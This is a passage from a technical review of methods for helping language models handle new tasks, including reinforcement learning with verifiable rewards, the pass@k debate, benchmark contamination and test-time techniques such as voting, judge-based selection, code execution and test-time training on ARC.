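Most of these sets are similar to the training data, which came from GSM8K. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with new numbers, and three others contain similar short word problems. Only TabMWP is clearly different, since the model has to find its numbers in a table. Wang and Zhang also list SVAMP among their training sets for the main experiment, so it hardly counts as a new task. Without SVAMP, the advantage over standard training grows from 3.9 to 4.3 points.

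The first column of scores is a bigger problem for the claim, because models given a few examples in the prompt and no further training already averaged 79.97%. Most of the 3.9-point gain therefore recovers performance that standard training had lost. For Qwen3-8B, prompting alone scored 84.5%, higher than the new method's 83.2%.

Abstract descriptions do help, at least compared with full solutions. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training solutions for Llama 3.1 8B, the abstract ones led to 86.0% on GSM8K and the full ones to 81.4%. Full solutions of the same length as the abstract ones led to only 78.5%, so shorter text cannot be the reason. Wang and Zhang believe that the student learns reusable strategies. Imitating another model's calculations may also damage skills the student already has, with abstract descriptions doing less damage. After the first stage alone, students trained on abstract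 descriptions averaged 79.22% on the five sets, almost the same as the untrained models with examples, while students trained on full solutions averaged 71.87%.

The four models also attempted harder problems from AIME 2025, the AMC contest and the university-level Minerva set. Their scores, averaged over single and repeated attempts, were 3.0 to 3.7 points higher than with standard training. These problems are further from GSM8K in difficulty but are still mathematics. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-8B's rise on it from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two more problems solved.

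### Practice at combining new words

Meta-learning trains a model on many different tasks instead of many problems from one task. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a small transformer a new miniature language in every training episode. In one episode, the network might see that "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "dax fep" for three red circles, and then have to work out that "wif fep" stands for three green circles. The words had other meanings in the next episode, so memorising them didn't help. The network had to learn how to infer meanings from examples and combine them.

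The trained network interpreted new combinations about as accurately as people did and made some of the same kinds of mistake. This was important because critics had argued for decades that neural networks could not combine known parts systematically. But the test languages came from the same generator as the training languages, so under the standard, the network had learned to handle new members of one very large family. It still failed when the correct output had to be longer than any in its training.

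*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applied the method to grids of shapes, where the model has to combine transformations it has seen only separately. A transformer with a few million parameters did better than general models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on thousands of tasks of this kind. A large language model gets similar training when its data includes many different tasks with examples in the prompt. The regression experiments suggest that a model needs to train on enough different tasks before it can learn a new one. Nobody has shown that adding miniature languages to the training of a frontier model makes it better at unrelated tasks.

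### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a solution to copy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has to produce its own. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G different answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
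3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. Answer i has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

4. The update makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more probable, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The process repeats with other problems and the updated model.

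If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including any mistaken steps in an answer that turns out right.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximises

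$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing to gain from raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% in one round. The other term is a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the original model.

### Problems the model never solves

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean. All the advantages are then zero, and apart from the penalty the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

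| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

When a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, about 62 of every 63 groups are wasted. If it never solves the problem, no amount of training on that problem helps, although practice on easier ones may raise its success rate above zero.

Partial credit is another way out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, met the problem when they trained models on long random calculations whose answers had many decimal places. The models hardly ever gave exactly the right value, so rewards of 0 and 1 made training unstable. They replaced them with a score that depends on the distance between the model's answer a and the right answer b:

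$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AbstRaL's reward for nearly correct equations serves the same purpose, and removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the variants from 90.2% to 83.2%. Judging how close a wrong answer came is often much harder for a mathematical proof or an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

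### Whether it teaches anything new

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from answers it can already produce. Researchers disagree about whether this training does more than make existing solutions more frequent.

*SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning (RL) helps models generalise, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leads them to memorise their training data. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. The models first needed some supervised training so that they gave answers a program could check.

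The results of Wang and Zhang partly agree. Student models trained to imitate full solutions did much worse than untrained models given examples, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. In the AbstRaL comparison, however, Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse on variants after reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions than with prompting alone.

In *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

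An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first, because training has made one kind of solution more likely and eliminated another.

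When k is large, a model can find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the original models' successes at large k could therefore be lucky guesses, and checking this requires reading their reasoning. For a user who gets one answer, a rise from 11% to 45% is still a real improvement, whatever the model could have done before with more attempts.

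*OMEGA* (2025) separates three kinds of new mathematics problem: harder versions of a practised type, problems that combine skills the model practised separately, and problems that need a different approach from the practised one. Reinforcement learning clearly helped with the harder versions, which are the closest to the training data. It helped much less with the combinations and hardly at all with problems that needed a new approach.

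*ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer than earlier work had, on a wider range of tasks, and reports success on some tasks where the original model failed in every attempt. Those failures don't prove that the original model could never succeed. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, and at that rate nearly one in five groups of training attempts would contain a success to learn from. The original model may therefore have been able to solve these tasks already, but only rarely. If its successes were rare enough, this distinction matters little, because going from one success in a thousand attempts to reliable success is close to what people mean by learning a skill.

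These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short training on a narrow set of mathematics problems seems mainly to improve skills a model already has, while longer training on varied tasks gives it more chances to build a hard skill from easier ones. All four studies used models far smaller than those of 2026. The rise in ARC-AGI scores can't settle the dispute either, because developers have not said which tasks the newer models were trained on.

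### Gains from random rewards

Some of the evidence in this dispute was unreliable. In 2025, several groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random or wrong rewards, which should not improve a model. Llama models trained the same way did not improve. Wu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) found that the Qwen models had already memorised many of the test problems.

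Researchers gave each model the first 60% of the words of a problem and asked it to continue. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

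Training with random rewards can bring out memorised answers because of the clipping in GRPO. The random updates cancel on average, but once a token's probability has moved past a limit, clipping leaves a pull back towards the old value. If the old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pull can act in either direction. If it was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The probability can then pass only the lower limit, so the pull is always upward, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers already gives them a high probability, and training raises it further.

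Before training, the Qwen model did much worse when given problems in the official chat format, which it had not been trained to use. Much of its apparent progress in mathematics during training only brought it back to the accuracy it had without that format, so the gain would have looked smaller against a baseline measured without it.

To test reinforcement learning without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, with 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step expressions, which faded on the 10-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B also improved with correct rewards but did not pass the best of 16 attempts by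 its original version.

The researchers slightly overstate their case when they say that these results rule out the rival explanation, that Qwen benefits from any training because it is good at mathematics. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, and the reward was different too. A closer comparison would use new competition problems of the same type and difficulty as MATH-500. The recitation test is still direct evidence of contamination, and it is enough to make these models' gains on MATH-500 a poor guide to their performance on new problems. The experiment with correct rewards does not show transfer to new tasks, because the 300 test expressions came from the same generator as the 700 training expressions.

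Test problems can also enter during reinforcement learning, as ZebraLogic problems did for Olmo 3. Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that existing methods for detecting such contamination are hardly better than guessing. Their own method looks for answers in which the model has settled on a single narrow line of reasoning. It does much better than the older methods, but they tested it on contamination they had created for the test.

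### After a developer repairs one riddle

When a failure becomes well known, a developer can add it to the training data. If a new model then correctly answers that the cowboy who left on Monday rode out the next day, it may have learned to read riddles more carefully, or it may just as well have learned a new answer to that one riddle. Both explanations fit the correct answer, just as two rules can fit the same training data.

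Training a model on many riddles with plain answers can cause a new error, because the model could learn that anything resembling a riddle has a plain answer. It could then miss that the horse is called Sunday in the original riddle, but still get a perfect score on a test that included only altered riddles.

A fair test of whether training has fixed a general fault has to include kinds of problem that the training did not cover. Testers could divide a large collection of problems by the kind of change, such as a removed obstacle, an impossible premise or an irrelevant fact, and let the developer train on half of the kinds. They would then test the model on the other half, using problems written after training ended and kept private. They would include unaltered problems so that the model would gain nothing by always expecting a change. For comparison, they would give the same test to a copy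 of the model that had received the same amount of ordinary training, and to the original model with a prompt that warned it about altered problems.

Suppose the repaired model's score rises from 40% to 95% on the kinds of change it was trained on, but only from 40% to 43% on other kinds, where the copy with ordinary training reaches 42%. The developer has then fixed known failures and very little else. If the score on the other kinds instead rose to 75%, with no loss on the unaltered problems, that would be good evidence that the model had become better at working from the problem as written.

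## Methods applied while the model answers

These methods start once the model receives a new task, whereas developers have to retrain a model before they know which new tasks it will receive. The model can reason for longer, answer several times, run code, or train briefly on the examples that come with the task.

### Longer reasoning

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To answer 27 × 43 + 16 × 58 immediately, it would have to fit two multiplications and an addition into very few passes through its layers. If it first writes 1,161 and 928, it then only has to add them. Extra steps also let a model check its answer, try a second method or drop an approach that isn't working.

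Most of these methods help only if the model interprets the problem correctly. Suppose a model interprets an altered problem correctly with probability c and then solves it with probability s, and a wrong interpretation always gives a wrong answer. Its accuracy is cs. If longer reasoning raises s from 0.8 to 0.98, accuracy rises from 76% to 93% when c is 0.95, but only from 40% to 49% when c is 0.5. Checking the calculation does not expose a wrong interpretation. For example, a model that applies the Fibonacci sequence to a problem about infertile rabbits can check every addition and find no mistake.

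The earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this account. Thinking raised its score on linguistics problems in respelled languages and lowered it on altered puzzles. The linguistics problems required a lot of inference, while the puzzles required almost none and resembled famous ones.

Jang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model, with QwQ-32B, its reasoning counterpart, on altered competition mathematics. The last column counts only answers whose early reasoning reflected the problem's conditions.

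| Source of the altered problems | Model | Early reasoning reflects the conditions | Correct | Correct when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6% | 45.8% | 59.1% |
| AIME | QwQ-32B | 81.8% | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.4% | 40.9% | 56.0% |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B | 71.4% | 34.8% | 47.6% |

The reasoning model recognised the conditions slightly more often but gave fewer correct answers. The margins of error on accuracy are 6 to 8 points and overlap, so the table shows no clear benefit from reasoning but does not prove that it does harm. The two models also differ in training.

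The last column suggests that the formula cs doesn't account for models losing track of conditions they have read correctly, as the Qwen3 models often did on altered puzzles. Jang and colleagues found a consistent drift towards the original problem's solution in reasoning models but not in conventional ones. Reminding a model of the conditions may therefore help more than adding steps. Small open models did better when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted them to list what the problem states.

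### Voting among repeated attempts

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts at a problem can give different answers. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, has the model attempt the problem several times and takes the most common final answer.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts give the same answer. With eleven attempts, the right answer needs at least six votes, which happens with probability

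$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

If the wrong attempts all give different answers, two right attempts are enough to win the vote. The table shows how often the vote is right in each case.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 11 votes, wrong attempts agree | 101 votes, wrong attempts agree | 11 votes, wrong attempts all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | 99.9% |

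A model that is right 40% of the time can end up with 25% or 97% accuracy after voting, depending only on how its mistakes are distributed. Random slips, such as a dropped carry, produce many different wrong numbers, which rarely win a vote. Shared errors have a common cause, such as a famous riddle in the training data or an obvious but wrong reading of the text. Because every attempt uses the same weights and prompt, such an error keeps recurring, and extra votes make it more likely to win.

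Voting can widen a variant gap. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each original problem and 40% of the time on each variant, and its wrong attempts at a problem all give the same answer. Its average accuracy is 50% and its variant gap is 20 points. Voting over eleven attempts leaves the average at 50% but widens the gap to about 51 points.

### Judging the candidates instead of counting them

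If the most common answer is wrong, a better selection method might still find the right one among the others. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system built on this idea. ARC allows two guesses for each test grid, and the system chooses them as follows:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate solutions. Some work from the grids as text, some from slightly distorted pictures of them, and some write a program.
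2. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system generates no more.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their reasoning and names a first and a second choice. A judge may also combine parts of several candidates into a new grid.
4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the guesses.

The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $38.99 a task. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard when this result came out, scored 54.2% at $15.72 a task. Results on the public tasks, which have 167 test grids, show the selection step in more detail. The first two rows below are calculated from the gains Land reports.

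| How the two guesses are chosen | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common candidates | 120 (72%) |
| Judges, without combined grids | 127 (76%) |
| Judges, with combined grids | 128 (77%) |
| Perfect choice among the candidates | 144 (86%) |

Voting missed 24 grids for which at least one candidate was right, and the judges recovered a net 7 of them. That is a real gain for about 13% of the system's cost, but it doesn't support Land's claim that judging "reliably" recovers correct minority answers. Most of the advantage over single models probably came from having many varied candidates, since voting alone would have solved 72% of the public tasks, though Land also used those tasks to tune the system. He found that fixed reasoning templates and repeated revision made the candidates more alike and lowered the score.

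In one of the judges' successes, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight on another, and only one was right. The examples did not determine what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. In one of their failures, the examples showed water flowing downwards and the test grid added walls. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that handled them correctly.

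The judges can make the same errors as the candidates because the model that does the judging also produced most of the candidates. In another puzzle, the first eight candidates all used a colour key as it had worked in the examples, but the test had reversed it. Because the candidates agreed, the system classed the task as easy and stopped. This shortcut gave the right answer for 36 of the 37 grids on which the system used it, but agreement was good evidence of an easy task only because shared errors were rare among such tasks.

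Land expected single models to catch up, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had overtaken his system.

### Why code did not make answers more robust

A model can also write a program and leave the calculation to a computer, which removes arithmetic slips. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested whether this makes a model less sensitive to new names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic in three ways: with written reasoning, with a single Python program, and with code written one step at a time, seeing each result before writing the next step.

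| Method | Originals | Variants | Variant gap (points) | Right on the original, wrong on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 |

Code did not help, and the small differences in favour of written reasoning were not significant (p = 0.096). These differences are even less certain than the p-value suggests, because the 1,000 variants come from only 100 templates. On one template, about a house with corn and cannoli, written reasoning failed on 2 of 11 variants and the two code methods failed on 9 each. These seven extra failures could account for about half of the single program's excess over written reasoning in the last column, and all of the excess of code in steps.

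Running code probably brought no benefit because Haiku 4.5 rarely makes mistakes in grade-school arithmetic. Its remaining mistakes are in turning the text into a calculation, and an interpreter doesn't correct those. In one problem, a man has three pen pals and answers two letters a week from each. He writes five pages a letter at six minutes a page, which takes 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours. With code in steps, the model answered six hours every time on the original problem. Kutakh thinks it counted the letters the man received as well as those he wrote. Each line of such a program would run without an error, so the results would give the model no reason to check its work.

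All three methods got another problem wrong every time. Kutakh sees this as a failure of understanding, but the answer key may be at fault. In the problem, Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, her flowers grow one foot wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and pays $6 for each new one. The key's answer of $342 is based on 74 plants, or 111 divided by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. With the width included, 45 plants fit exactly, at a cost of $168. The model's answer of about $162 allows for the width and corresponds to 44 plants, so it was much closer than the key's.

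Code helps more when calculation is the weak point. In earlier work that Kutakh reviews, larger numbers lowered accuracy by about 14% with programs and about 70% with written reasoning, but irrelevant facts lowered it slightly more with programs. Code can also help with an unfamiliar rule if running it shows whether the rule is right. The agents that learned to write Brainfuck could run their programs and see wrong output. A program for an ARC task must at least reproduce the example pairs, whereas a word problem has no such examples to check against.

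### Training on the task's own examples

Test-time training goes further and changes some of the model's weights for a single task. Cole and Osman (2025) describe such a system in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. An early version won an ARC competition in 2023, and the final version scored 58% on ARC's private test set. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, examined which parts of the method matter.

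Take an ARC task with three example pairs in which closed outlines turn red inside. The method works as follows:

1. It hides the output of one pair and treats the other two as examples. This gives three practice tasks with known answers, or six if the order of the examples also varies.
2. It rotates and reflects all the grids in a practice task together, or swaps their colours. The rule stays essentially the same. With the eight rotations and reflections of a square, six practice tasks become 48. The researchers used at most 250.
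3. It freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, on the practice tasks.
4. The adapted model solves the real test input in several rotated or reflected versions, and the program reverses each transformation.
5. The three most common answers from each transformation enter a final vote, which chooses the two guesses.
6. The next task starts with a new adapter.

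The adapter makes step 3 affordable. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 64 columns in B and 64 rows in A, the adapter holds 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the full procedure raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Voting contributed to this gain, and the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on artificial ARC-like tasks. In tests on 80 tasks, a smaller model solved 16 fewer tasks without the transformations, a drop of 55%. It solved 11 fewer when trained on separate input-output pairs instead of whole practice tasks. The model apparently benefits from practising how to infer a rule, and not just from seeing the pairs again.

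Combined with a system that writes programs, the method scored 61.9% on the public tasks, close to the average human score of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. The researchers suggest that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data. They had also tuned the method on 80 of the public tasks, which may have inflated the public score.

The method also works outside grids. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% with ten examples per task and no rotations. The largest gains came on tasks with a clear pattern, such as matching brackets. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which require calculation in steps, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The model answered without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether this training would still help a model that writes out its reasoning first.

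*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports that a similar system took 98 hours of initial fine-tuning on an H100, a data-centre processor, and then 51 seconds per task on a consumer graphics card. Each puzzle takes little time, but the computation must be repeated for every new task, and the user needs access to the weights.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their pretraining. Long reasoning has since produced much higher scores, at least on ARC, where Akyürek and colleagues already list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

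### Small networks trained on puzzles alone

Some researchers train on each task without using a language model. TRM, a network with 7 million parameters, applies the same few layers repeatedly. An inner loop updates its working state and an outer loop revises its answer, so a small network can carry out a long calculation. VARC, with 18 million parameters, treats the grids as images and works without these loops.

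Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained both networks under the same conditions. They measured the training on each task by

$$B = D \times V \times P,$$

where D is the number of example pairs, V the number of transformed versions of the task, and P the number of times the network sees each version. With three pairs, 51 versions and 100 presentations, B is 15,300. With 1,001 versions it is 300,300, about twenty times as much. The accuracies below are for the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

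| | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without pretraining | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Best accuracy with pretraining on other ARC tasks | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Median gain from the larger training budget per task | 6.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPU-hours for 400 tasks, smaller budget | 12–18 | 10–14 |
| GPU-hours for 400 tasks, larger budget | 191–198 | 149–153 |

Without pretraining, VARC starts each task with no experience and still solves more than a third of the tasks. Contamination cannot explain this result, because the network has never seen another puzzle. But the researchers supplied important knowledge by choosing transformations based on the fact that a rule still holds after rotation and a change of colours, and nobody has a list of such transformations for most new tasks.

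Twenty times as much training on each task helped in every comparison, but it raised GPU time per task from 1.5–3 minutes to 22–30. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The scores are lower than the 54.5% for VARC and 44.6% for TRM in the original papers. The original VARC trained on hundreds of thousands of additional generated examples, and the original TRM trained on the example pairs of the test tasks together with its other training data. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck allowed neither and reset the network after every task, so their test is closer to one in which the network meets a new task unprepared.

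### Writing the rule before seeing the question

In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to state a general rule before it answers. One of their tasks asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The model sees three examples, and the answer to each is yes. The new question describes a walk of 4 steps north, 2 south, 3 east and 1 west, which ends two steps north and two east of the start. A model without this training copied the "yes" from the most similar example, while the trained model wrote a rule about coordinates, applied it and answered no.

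The method divides the work between two copies of a model. The first sees only the examples and writes a rule, a procedure and a note on where the rule applies. The second applies this text to the question. Only the first copy learns, through reinforcement learning, and its reward is

$$R = E\,(1 + 0.5\,C),$$

where E measures how far the rule improved the second copy's accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the task, and C, between 0 and 1, is the second copy's confidence in its answer. The weights therefore change in advance, over many tasks. When a new task arrives, the model only writes and applies a rule.

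The main test used subtasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, that the training had left out:

| Model | Answers directly from the examples | Writes a rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untrained | 84.0% | 78.7% |

Models without this training, even GPT-5, did worse when asked to write a rule, so the training taught Qwen something about writing usable rules. When the trained model answers without writing a rule, it keeps only 2.3 of the 9.7 points it gained, though Wang and colleagues emphasise that the gain persists. The same method improved Gemma-3-4B by 10.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 4.

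The test tasks may not all have been new. The paper lists Boolean expressions, elementary mathematics and tracking shuffled objects as training tasks, but later reports results for all three as out-of-distribution. The method is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried ten alternatives, such as using fewer examples or a different weight for confidence, and nine had lower accuracy than the untrained model's 53.3%, including one at 3.7%.

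The largest trained model has 8 billion parameters, and the main results are for models with thinking off. The test tasks also came with worked examples, which an altered riddle lacks, so the results do not show whether the method would help with one. Another language model judged that the training improved rules that state procedures and constraints but worsened those based on analogy or on extending a pattern.

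### What each method needs and leaves behind

| Method | What it needs | Where it helps most | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | More tokens | Long or hard problems that the model reads correctly | Nothing, unless the software keeps the text |
| Voting | Several attempts and answers that can be compared | Random slips | Nothing |
| Search with a judge | Many varied candidates and a capable judge | Tasks on which the right answer is a minority view | Nothing |
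| Code | An interpreter, and ideally examples to test against | Large numbers, long procedures, rules that a program can check | The program, if someone saves it |
| Test-time training | Worked examples, access to the weights, computing time | New rules that the examples make clear | Nothing, if the adapter is discarded |
| Meta-induction | Training on many tasks, then a few examples of the new one | New tasks with an explicit rule or procedure | The skill of writing rules, but not the new rule |

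Most of these methods have to start again with each task, even if the next one uses the same rule. Within a longer task, the software around the model can avoid some repeated work by keeping earlier reasoning, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Keeping what a model learns from one task can lower its accuracy on others. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter on all the ARC tasks, the model solved 7 fewer of the 80 than with a separate adapter for each task. ARC tasks all look alike, so the model could not easily match each rule to its task. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make the tasks easy to distinguish, a shared adapter raised accuracy.

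Several of these methods do not work on altered riddles. A riddle comes with no example pairs to train on and no test that a program could run. Attempts that rely on the same memory of the original riddle will agree with one another, so comparing them will not reveal the mistake. A model can still solve an altered riddle by reasoning for longer, but only if it uses the extra steps to reread the riddle.
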